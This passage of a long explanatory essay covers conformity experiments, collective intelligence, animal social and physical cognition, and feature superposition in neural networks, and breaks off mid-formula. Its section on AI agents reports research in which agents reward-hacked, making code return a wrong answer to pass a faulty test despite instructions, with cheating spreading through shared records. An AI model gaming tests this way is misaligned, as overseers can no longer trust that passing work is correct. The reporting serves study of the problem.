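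In New York, Deutsch and Gerard tried to vary the normative pressure in Asch's task. Their participants faced 24 rounds in which the others gave a wrong answer. Those who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.1 errors, while those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.9. Another set of participants behind partitions were told that they belonged to a team and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. They made an average of 12.5 errors, although every error hurt their team's chances. Seven of these 15 participants mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, but none of the participants without a team did. In Bern, by contrast, paying individuals for accuracy reduced errors. Deutsch and Gerard's samples were very small, and team members may also have trusted one another more, but the result suggests that loyalty to a group can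 make its members less accurate even when the group would benefit from accuracy.

Participants who wrote down their answers before hearing the others made fewer than three errors on average, even when nobody was going to collect the sheet. A committee can do the same by asking members to write down their opinions before the discussion starts.

The participants behind partitions still made errors in about a quarter of the rounds. Some of them had not realised that their answers were anonymous, but others may have taken the majority's answers as evidence. Bond and Smith likewise found no significant difference between experiments with public and private answers, although only 14 of the 133 experiments used private answers. An experiment on eyewitness testimony, which Franzen and Mader also discuss, offered $20 to the most accurate participants. The prize roughly halved conformity when the task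 was easy and increased it when the task was hard. Both effects make sense for people who want to be right, since other people's answers are more useful when one's own judgement is less reliable.

Asch's interviews suggest that both kinds of influence were at work. Some participants quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others thought something was wrong with themselves and tried to hide it. Many suspected that the rest of the group was following the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. A few came to believe the majority was right but kept reporting what they saw because they felt it was their duty.

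### When the majority is good evidence

Suppose Ana answers a yes-or-no question of a kind she gets right 80% of the time. She thinks the answer is yes, but three colleagues, who are each right 70% of the time, say no. If both answers were equally likely at the start and everyone judged independently, each colleague's answer multiplies the odds of "no" by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Ana's answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

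Odds of "no" = 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 × 0.25 ≈ 3.2

That is a probability of 76%, so Ana should change her mind, even though she is the best judge of the four. But if two of the colleagues simply repeated what the third had said, the three answers count as one. The odds of "no" are then 2.33 × 0.25, or about 0.58, which is a probability of 37%, so Ana should keep her answer. If she doesn't know whether they copied, she should keep it as long as she thinks the chance of copying is above about 32%.

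People can also make the same mistake without copying each other, for instance if they all read the same misleading report. This is likely to be a serious problem for AI systems. A hundred copies of one model have had the same training, so their unanimous answer may be little more reliable than one copy's answer.

The same reasoning helps to explain why Asch's participants found their situation so confusing. If everyone independently judges lines correctly 99% of the time, a participant should trust even two people who agree on a different answer over his own eyes. Yet several people that accurate would hardly ever make the same obvious mistake by coincidence. A participant who was sure of what he saw had reason to suspect that the others' answers had a common cause, and they did, because Asch had told them what to say.

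### Social skill in groups

Groups can benefit from their members' independent judgements only if members voice them, and people who read one another well may find it easier to draw out a quiet colleague. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a general factor accounted for 43–44% of the variance. In the first of two studies, groups' scores on this factor correlated at 0.52 with how well they then played checkers against a computer.

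This "collective intelligence" correlated 0.26 with members' average score on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, and only 0.15 with their average intelligence. We would therefore expect a group one standard deviation above average on the Eyes test to do better than about 60% of groups. Among groups whose members wore devices that recorded their speech, those in which a few people did most of the talking did worse (a correlation of −0.41). Groups with more women did better, largely because women scored higher on the Eyes test.

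Differences in intelligence probably explain little of the more perceptive groups' advantage, even though scores on the Eyes test correlate with intelligence. If that correlation is 0.24, as Baker and colleagues found, controlling for intelligence would lower the figure for the Eyes test only from 0.26 to about 0.23. A more important limitation is that some of the tasks, such as negotiation, directly require social skill. Members' intelligence may also matter more than it appeared to in these groups, since earlier meta-analyses found that its correlation with group performance was about 0.28.

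In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) re-examined the evidence for the general factor and argued that there was not yet enough to conclude that it exists. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Caution was reasonable, because the first study of the factor had only 40 groups and drew the factor from five tasks.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its collective intelligence, followed by its members' individual skill and then its composition. Groups with more women again did better, and social perceptiveness again explained the difference. But *The Structure of Collective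 Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed a dataset of the same size and found a hierarchy of three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. Woolley, who helped propose the general factor and worked on both analyses, now sees more structure beneath it.

The number of factors makes little difference to whether social skill helps a group reason. The correlations suggest that it helps somewhat, although they don't prove that training people to read faces would make their group smarter. They also fit poorly with the idea that attention to other people makes groups converge on bad answers. A perceptive chairman may notice that an engineer looks doubtful and ask her why, drawing out the kind of dissent Asch's participants lacked.

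### Cheating among AI agents

AI agents, models that use tools and act with little human direction, increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several experiments from the same year on conformity in groups of language models, including one by De Marzo and colleagues. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

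Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that cheated typically wrote code to return the wrong answer the test expected. The set-up partly resembles Asch's, because an agent could get its code accepted by giving an answer that the evidence contradicted.

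Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied in other models. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

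Dissent reduced cheating, as it had reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. When the record showed that one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents did the same. One honest agent's warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to two. But the check had not marked any of this code as accepted. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

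Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside such planned experiments. A swarm of agents was working on mathematical proofs, and the platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library. Agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

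In such cases it is hard to tell influence from selection. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents at OpenAI that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. It points out that the agents who used the exploits would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem in most of the experiments by planting the cheat and controlling which agents saw it.

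### Social influence or copying?

Vaid argues that agents respond to a group's approval much as people do. Models learn from human writing, which is full of conformity, and developers train them to produce work that people like, which can also make them sycophantic towards a single user. On this view, an agent that sees an accepted cheat learns what the group tolerates. Vaid also considers a simpler explanation, that the agent learns from the record that the method works. Language models readily copy methods from the text they are given, whoever wrote it.

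The table shows how often gpt-5.6-luna cheated under different conditions. Small differences between rows from different experiments mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty team record | 6% |
| Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| An accepted cheat, presented as the agent's own earlier attempt | 86% |
| An accepted cheat, presented as a teammate's work | 100% |
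| A teammate's cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents that had no teammates but had read a single sentence about acceptance cheated more often (44%) than agents in teams that saw an empty record without that sentence (6%). Agents that were shown cheating copied it nearly as often when it was presented as their own work as when it was presented as a teammate's. This 14-point difference is the clearest sign of a social effect, although it might have been larger if cheating had not already reached 100%. In another experiment, showing agents an unattributed cheat raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. An endorsement from the cheater in the team chat did not increase cheating either.

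The same code spread much more when the record showed it as accepted, so copying a method cannot be the whole explanation. Vaid also measured the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission to cheat). Agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw it unlabelled scored 0.35. The acceptance seems to have worked partly as permission. But it came from an automatic check, so an agent could respond to it without any idea of what its teammates thought.

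These experiments therefore provide little evidence of social attunement, whether that means skill at understanding others or a wish to please them. They come closer to showing informational influence, since agents could learn from the record both how to pass and what the system would accept. A version of Deutsch and Gerard's partitions would help to detect normative influence. Researchers could show all agents the same record, but tell half that teammates would read their submissions and the other half that nobody would.

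The influence was also mostly short-lived. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. The model's parameters had not changed, so little of the influence remained without the earlier conversation.

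Reading teammates' work probably does not have to damage an agent's judgement, because models respond to it differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of record as the other models and still reported the faulty test every time. This result may depend partly on the setting, because Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

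## What do other animals show about social and physical intelligence?

Some biologists think that animals became intelligent largely because they had to live with one another, an idea called the social intelligence hypothesis. In his 1976 essay *The Social Function of Intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that an ape can find food by fairly simple means, but its companions are harder to deal with because they react to what it does and have aims of their own. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) lists some of the demands of group life, such as keeping track of relationships, recognising good partners and outwitting rivals.

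The broad version of the hypothesis implies that social and analytic abilities evolved together, because selection for handling companions also improved general learning and memory. A narrower version holds that group life produced special skills for dealing with others, which could improve while skill with tools stayed the same or even declined.

Animal researchers usually contrast social cognition with physical cognition, which means dealing with space, quantities, tools and causes. Physical cognition is the closest thing to analytic skill that they can test, but tasks such as choosing the right tool don't require an animal to accept an unwelcome conclusion.

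### Brains, food and company

Much of the early evidence concerned brain size. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain. The share of fruit in their diet was not related to the relative size of the neocortex.

Alex DeCasien recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that as an undergraduate she was convinced by the social brain hypothesis, the idea that primates evolved large brains to manage social life. She later noticed that two studies claimed to support the hypothesis even though one found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other in species where both sexes have several mates. In 2017 she and her colleagues published *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, which covered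 144 species. After they allowed for body size and ancestry, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size. Fruit is patchy and often needs peeling or extracting, so finding and eating it may take more intelligence, and it also supplies more energy for the brain.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected that the usual statistical method assumes species adapt instantly. A monkey whose ancestors switched to leaves fairly recently may have a brain that is still shrinking. When they allowed for such delays in 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size not explained by body size. Species with more complex mating systems tended to evolve larger brains, but larger groups were associated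 with very slightly smaller brains. The results also depend on how brain size is measured. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 earlier analyses and found that social life was consistently related to the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet was related to brain size relative to the body.

None of these findings suggests that social and physical skills compete with each other. The most plausible trade-off in this research is between the brain and the gut. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that the large digestive system leaf-eaters need may leave less energy for the brain. Whether the social intelligence hypothesis holds seems to depend on the kind of animal. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* found no link between social life and overall brain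 size in carnivores, and noted that bears are largely solitary but have relatively large brains.

### Skills that rise together

Brain size is only a rough guide to what an animal can do, so Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food. They added reports of deception from a published collection and corrected the counts for how much scientists had studied each species.

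Across 62 species, all five measures were positively related, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.74. A single component, much like the general factor in human tests, accounted for 65% of the variance. It also predicted how well 18 kinds of primate did in laboratory tests, with a correlation of 0.60.

Some of this agreement may come from how the researchers counted reports. If a chimpanzee learned to use a tool by watching another, the report could count towards both social learning and tool use, which would raise the correlation between them (0.69). Species with many reports of tool use also tended to have many reports of deception (a correlation of 0.58), and this is better evidence because the deception reports came from a separate collection.

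In the allocation model, a positive correlation can hide a trade-off when total resources differ greatly, and primate brains range from under 2 grams in mouse lemurs to well over a kilogram in humans. Reader and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after controlling for relative brain volume. If social and technical skills competed for brain tissue, this control should have weakened or reversed the positive correlations, but the results were much the same. Volume is an imperfect measure of what a brain can do, so the analysis could have missed a weak trade-off, but it still counts against a strong one.

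Social and technical abilities seem to have evolved together, which supports the broad version of the hypothesis. However, species that live in larger groups did not score significantly higher on the general component, which challenges it. Reader and colleagues note that group size is a crude measure of social complexity, since an animal may have many neighbours and few real relationships.

Comparing individuals of one species avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. Ashton, Ridley and colleagues tested 56 wild magpies in Western Australia, from groups of three to 12 birds (*Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, 2018). To get cheese from a transparent tube, a bird had to go round to the open end instead of pecking at the wall. It also had to learn which of two shades of blue marked a well containing cheese, learn the reverse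 when the researchers swapped the shades, and remember which of eight wells held food.

Magpies that did well on one of four tasks tended to do well on the others, and birds from larger groups did better on all four. Among young birds, the link with group size was absent 100 days after they left the nest but strong at 200 and 300 days, which suggests that growing up in a larger group improves learning. But only 15 birds were tested at 200 days and 10 at 300. Inherited differences between groups are an unlikely explanation, because most chicks have a father from outside the group.

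*Smarter through group living?* (Smulders, 2018) offers another explanation. All the tasks used food as the reward, and birds in large groups may face more competition for food and so try harder to get it. Ashton and colleagues checked body mass and foraging efficiency but did not measure how much each bird would eat when food was unlimited.

None of the four tasks was social, so the study could not show whether birds that are good with other birds are also good at physical problems. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) added a social task in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*. A magpie watched a person hide cheese in one of eight wells and then searched for it. Scores on this task barely correlated with scores on three physical tasks (0.08, 0.08 and −0.06). The researchers tentatively concluded that magpies have separate social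 and physical abilities.

That conclusion rests on a single social task, and the physical tasks were hardly correlated with one another either (0.12 to 0.18). With about 55 birds and the researchers' strict threshold, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.30 roughly two-thirds of the time. The results are therefore compatible with a modest positive relationship like the one in humans.

The effects of social contact may also depend on the kind of contact. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026), in *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, watched 89 adult magpies for more than 400 hours. Birds that had more encounters with other groups and other species did no better on cognitive tasks. The researchers also describe earlier work in which magpies that were frequent targets of aggression learned associations better, while those that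 often started fights tended to do worse.

Studies of other species give mixed results. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species. Lemurs from species that live in larger groups did better only on the social task, which fits the narrower version of the hypothesis. But *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* found that Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable than Bornean ones, were also better at solving problems under the same zoo conditions.

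### Toddlers and apes

The best-known evidence for separate social skills comes from the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks. The physical tasks include tracking a hidden reward, choosing the larger quantity and using a stick to reach food. The social tasks include copying a solution, understanding pointing and working out what a person was trying to do. Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the battery to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007).

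The children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social trials, the children scored 74% and both ape species about 35%. In one task, food was stuck inside a tube and an experimenter showed how to get it out. According to the press release *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), the apes bit the tube or tried to break it, while the children followed the example.

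Two-year-old children are much better than chimpanzees at social tasks and no worse at physical ones. If humans had gained social skill at the expense of physical skill, the children should have done worse on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues argue instead that early social skills let children learn from others, which later improves their physical reasoning too.

The primatologists Christophe Boesch and Frans de Waal objected that the comparison was unfair because the experimenters were human. Unlike the children, the apes faced a stranger of another species, through a mesh or a plastic window. The chimpanzees had been orphaned by the bushmeat trade and raised by people alongside other young apes. These conditions probably exaggerated the social gap, but they can't easily explain why the chimpanzees did so well on physical tasks with the same experimenters.

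Later results also raise doubts about the battery itself. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons scored much like apes. *The lemur baseline* found that lemurs roughly matched apes on the social tasks and that great apes scored below most species on the theory-of-mind scale. Lemurs are unlikely to understand intentions better than chimpanzees, so the scale may partly measure how readily an animal looks where a human is looking.

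*Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hare and colleagues, 2010) came closer to finding species with opposite strengths. It compared the 106 chimpanzees with 34 bonobos, which also lived in an African sanctuary after losing their mothers. The two species separated only one or two million years ago. Wild chimpanzees use many tools, while wild bonobos use few but tolerate one another more around food. The table shows approximate average scores.

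| Scale | Chimpanzees | Bonobos |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 69% |
| Quantities | 68% | 65% |
| Tools and causality | 66% | 51% |
| Social learning | 13% | 8% |
| Communication | 57% | 51% |
| Theory of mind | 41% | 53% |

Bonobos and chimpanzees showed statistically significant differences only in theory of mind and in understanding tools and causality. Both differences remained when the researchers compared the bonobos with 34 chimpanzees of similar age and sex. The bonobos' social advantage was limited to the theory-of-mind scale, which had just two tasks, following a person's gaze and working out a person's intention.

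Differences in interest could also explain much of this pattern. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* found that bonobos make more eye contact than chimpanzees, and notes that some captive bonobos have matched or beaten chimpanzees at using tools. An animal that watches faces and ignores tools will learn more about faces. The trade-off would then be in how the animal spends its time, and a bonobo with a good reason to use tools might largely overcome it.

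Differences between species are also weak evidence about individuals. When Herrmann and colleagues re-examined the 2007 data, chimpanzees' scores on quantity, causality and communication tasks grouped together, and only their scores on spatial tasks were separate. Children's scores formed separate social, physical and spatial groups. The chimpanzee result is hard to reconcile with the idea that apes who understand gestures well tend to be bad at understanding causes.

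### Dogs, wolves and tame foxes

Dogs offer another comparison because they were domesticated from wolves and have lived among people for thousands of years. According to the review *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, dogs seem to be better than apes at using human pointing to find food, although researchers dispute how poor apes are at it. Dogs also do rather badly on tasks that involve physical causes, so they may look as if they gave up some physical intelligence for social intelligence.

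Lampe, Bräuer and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves*, tested 12 wolves, 14 dogs that lived in packs under the same conditions as the wolves, and 12 pet dogs. Each animal had to choose which of two containers held food. For communicative cues, the experimenter caught the animal's attention and then looked or pointed at the right container. For causal cues, she hid under the table so that the animal had only physical evidence, such as the rattle of food in a shaken container. For behavioural cues, she reached for a container or tried to open it without addressing the animal.

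The wolves, pet dogs and pack dogs used the communicative cues equally well. No group did better than chance with the behavioural cues. Only the wolves succeeded with the causal cues, even though they spent less time watching the table. The pet dogs and pack dogs did equally well with all three types of cue, so living in a human home made no measurable difference.

If dogs had traded causal understanding for social skill, they should have beaten the wolves at something social, but here they did not. The simpler explanation is that dogs needed to solve fewer problems for themselves once people fed them. Even that explanation is uncertain. The wolves' advantage did not depend significantly on the type of cue, so they may just have been somewhat better overall. The wolves had also grown up with people and been trained regularly. Lampe and colleagues add that wolves explore objects more persistently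 and may have learned more about them as a result.

Persistence also matters in an experiment by Ádám Miklósi and colleagues (2003), who taught hand-raised wolves and dogs to get food by opening a bin or pulling a rope. Both learned at a similar rate. When the experimenters secretly made the task impossible, the dogs soon turned to look at the person behind them, while the wolves mostly kept trying. The dogs may have been more ready to communicate, or the wolves more reluctant to give up. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* acknowledges that persistence might explain the result, but reports that dogs looked at humans more than wolves did even in a study where the wolves had much more human contact.

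A dog that looks at its owner may have chosen the best method available to it, since getting a person's help is often the quickest way for a pet to get into a closed bin. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where each animal turns for help than of how well it understands bins.

Experimental breeding gives better evidence about causes. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes, choosing as parents those that showed the least fear and aggression towards people. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues found that kits from this line followed human pointing and gaze to hidden food about as well as dog puppies did, and better than kits from a line not bred for tameness.

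The breeders selected foxes for tameness, not for skill at reading gestures, so the skill seems to have come with the change in temperament. A fox that is not afraid of a hand can pay attention to where the hand points. Tameness is closer to wanting to get along with people than to being able to understand them, but in these foxes it improved their ability to read gestures. The experiment did not include a broad set of physical tests, so it does not show whether tame foxes became worse at physical problems.

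### Copying useless steps

Human children learn from others so readily that they sometimes look less rational than chimpanzees. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing useful, and then put it through an opening at the front to get the reward.

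When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both steps. When it was transparent, they could see that the stick in the top only hit a barrier, and they mostly left that step out. The children copied it in both cases. Psychologists call this copying of unnecessary steps over-imitation.

Children who over-imitate, copying useless steps in a demonstration, can often tell which steps are useless, so over-imitation isn't clearly a case of social learning overriding causal reasoning. In a 2007 study by Derek Lyons and colleagues, children learned to point out a demonstrator's unnecessary actions, and still copied such actions on new puzzle boxes. Nicola McGuigan and colleagues (2011) found that adults copied useless steps even more faithfully than young children did. Adults understand such boxes better than four-year-olds, so a lack of causal understanding can't be the main explanation for over-imitation.

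Copying can also be sensible for someone who grows up surrounded by other people's techniques. Many peoples who eat bitter cassava soak, grate and ferment the root to remove poisons that produce cyanide. A child can't see which steps remove the poison, and one who skips a step that looks pointless may not suffer the effects until years later.

Suppose that a step takes c minutes, that leaving out a necessary step costs L minutes, and that p is the probability that this step is necessary. Copying it is worthwhile if

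p · L > c

If a step takes one minute and wrongly skipping it would ruin three hours of work, copying it saves time on average whenever the step has more than a 1 in 180 chance of mattering. A learner who knows little about a technique should therefore copy nearly everything. This doesn't justify copying with the transparent box, where anyone can see that the step almost certainly doesn't matter. Children may copy it out of a generally useful habit, or because they think the demonstrator wants them to. Adults who go along with a group have similarly mixed reasons.

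Over-imitation can still do harm, because a community that copies everything will preserve useless customs along with useful ones. The chimpanzees avoided the wasted effort, but people who kept only the steps they understood would find it very hard to pass on cassava processing.

### Did humans trade memory for language?

The primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa has proposed a trade-off between memory and language. He suggests that our common ancestor with chimpanzees had an excellent memory for things seen at a glance, and that humans lost it as language took over some of the brain's limited capacity. Language let people share what they had seen, which may have been more useful to them than remembering every detail.

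Matsuzawa's evidence comes mainly from Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. In experiments he published with Sana Inoue in 2007, five numerals appeared on a touchscreen and white squares then covered them. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, he was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students.

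But Ayumu had practised with numerals on a screen for a long time, and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people extensive practice, and they matched his accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) trained two students, who did better than Ayumu. The objection is strong because it removes the main fact that the proposal was supposed to explain. Chimpanzees might still learn the task faster than people, but to show that, researchers would have to give both species the same training from the start.

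Ayumu was also the best of the chimpanzees in the experiments, so his scores are a poor guide to his species. Even if chimpanzees and humans really do differ, language may not be the cause, because our ancestors' diet and habitat changed too. A difference also would not show that social skill reduces analytic skill, since people use language to reason and calculate as well as to get on with each other.

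### How much can species comparisons show?

If two species differ in two unrelated abilities, there is about a 50% chance that each species will be better at one of them. The contrast between bonobos and chimpanzees is therefore weak evidence of a general trade-off. Testing more animals would make the averages for those two species more precise, but the comparison would still involve only one evolutionary split. If the abilities were unrelated, five independent pairs of species would all show opposite strengths about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

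Related species inherit many of the same traits, so they provide few independent comparisons. Ten kinds of macaque may be clever only because their common ancestor was. Reader and colleagues therefore analysed the differences that arose after lineages split. The general component then accounted for 53% of the variance instead of 65%, but social learning, tool use and the other abilities still increased together. They estimate that high general intelligence evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. This shows that the combination is not an accident of a single lineage, but four cases are too few to establish what caused it.

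A species will be good at what its way of life requires, whether it depends on tools or on tolerant neighbours, so comparing two such species is weak evidence about whether one brain could be good at both social and technical tasks. Great apes and capuchins suggest that it can, since many reports describe both social learning and technical skill in these animals.

Breeding experiments can help show whether animals are weak in one ability because they gained another or because they have less need for it. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains, using several separate lines to guard against chance differences in ancestry. The large-brained females did better on a number-learning test, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young. If researchers bred animals for skill at reading companions in the same way, they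 could then test them on physical problems to see directly whether the social gain reduced analytic ability.

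## Do social and analytic skills compete for capacity in a neural network?

Any competition for capacity between social and analytic skills should be easiest to see in a neural network, because researchers control both the number of parameters and the training examples.

A neural network processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains neurons, units that combine the numbers they receive into a single number called an activation. A feature is a property of the text that the network represents, such as sarcasm in a remark or an error in a sum. If every neuron represented one feature, a layer of 10,000 neurons could represent 10,000 features. Each neuron that represented something about people would then leave one fewer for everything else.

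### Fitting in more features than neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can get round this limit by storing more features than it has neurons, which they call superposition. They treat each feature as a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too.

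"Toy Models of Superposition" describes tiny networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

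Rare features can share space with little interference because they seldom occur together. If two unrelated features each occur in 1% of passages, both occur in only about one passage in 10,000. A network could store sarcasm and a rule about fractions in opposite directions and rarely confuse them. Helping an embarrassed pupil with fractions requires social and analytic features at once, so interference would do more harm there. But if such situations are common in the training text, training should separate those features.

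Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how much of a dimension each feature gets. If W<sub>i</sub> is the list of weights that gives feature i its direction and strength, its capacity is

C<sub>i</sub> = (W<sub>i</sub> · W<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ<sub>j</sub> (W<sub>i</sub> · W<sub>j</sub>)²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives zero for directions at right angles. The sum runs over all the features, including i. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and one that the network does not represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

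Suppose two opposed features share one dimension, with weights of +1 and −1. For the first feature, the top of the fraction is (1 × 1)² = 1 and the bottom is (1 × 1)² + (1 × −1)² = 2, so its capacity is one half, as is the second feature's. If the second weight shrinks to −0.5, the first feature's capacity rises to 0.8 and the second's falls to 0.2. The features trade off because their capacities always sum to 1, so one can gain only if the other loses. A second dimension would let both features have a capacity of 1.

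Scherlis and colleagues found that training puts capacity wherever it reduces the network's errors most. When their model has three dimensions for six rarely active, equally important features, each feature gets half a dimension. If one feature becomes two and a half times as important as the others, it gets a whole dimension, and the other five get 0.4 each. So if that feature were social and the other five analytic, a developer who made it that much more important by adding examples that depend on it would reduce each analytic feature's capacity by a fifth. With six dimensions, each feature would get a whole one and there would be no trade-off, just as there was none when the burying beetles had a large carcass.

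Real text probably contains more features than any network has dimensions, so some features will still get too little capacity. But as networks grow, those features should be less and less useful.

### How crowded are real neurons?

For several years, superposition was the leading explanation for neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs.

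Cammarata also trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories instead of mixing unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to all cars, while a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. If the same is true of social features, a small language model would group shame, guilt and disappointment together as "upset" rather than mix shame with something unrelated, such as fractions. It would probably distinguish kinds of fraction just as poorly. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

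Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's workings as the features that researchers extract with a separately trained network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what sets them off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron responds to questions about both the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program, which looks like a muddle until one sees that it promotes the word "John" in both cases. (The program is called John the Ripper.)

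Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat superposition as the way models make the most of their capacity. Cammarata's colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely mixed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

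Different passages use different neurons, so that result doesn't mean that most of the network is empty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models. Within each of four model families, larger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Larger models therefore seem to use much of their extra capacity.

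Researchers disagree about how networks arrange features, but both sides accept that a network's capacity is limited. Neither side has shown that social features take capacity from analytic ones.

### Interference during training

Skills can also get in each other's way during training, even when a network has plenty of room. At each step, training works out how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. This list of numbers is called the gradient, g. Training then moves every parameter a small distance against it. After a step of size η on task A, the error on task B changes by roughly

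−η (g<sub>A</sub> · g<sub>B</sub>)

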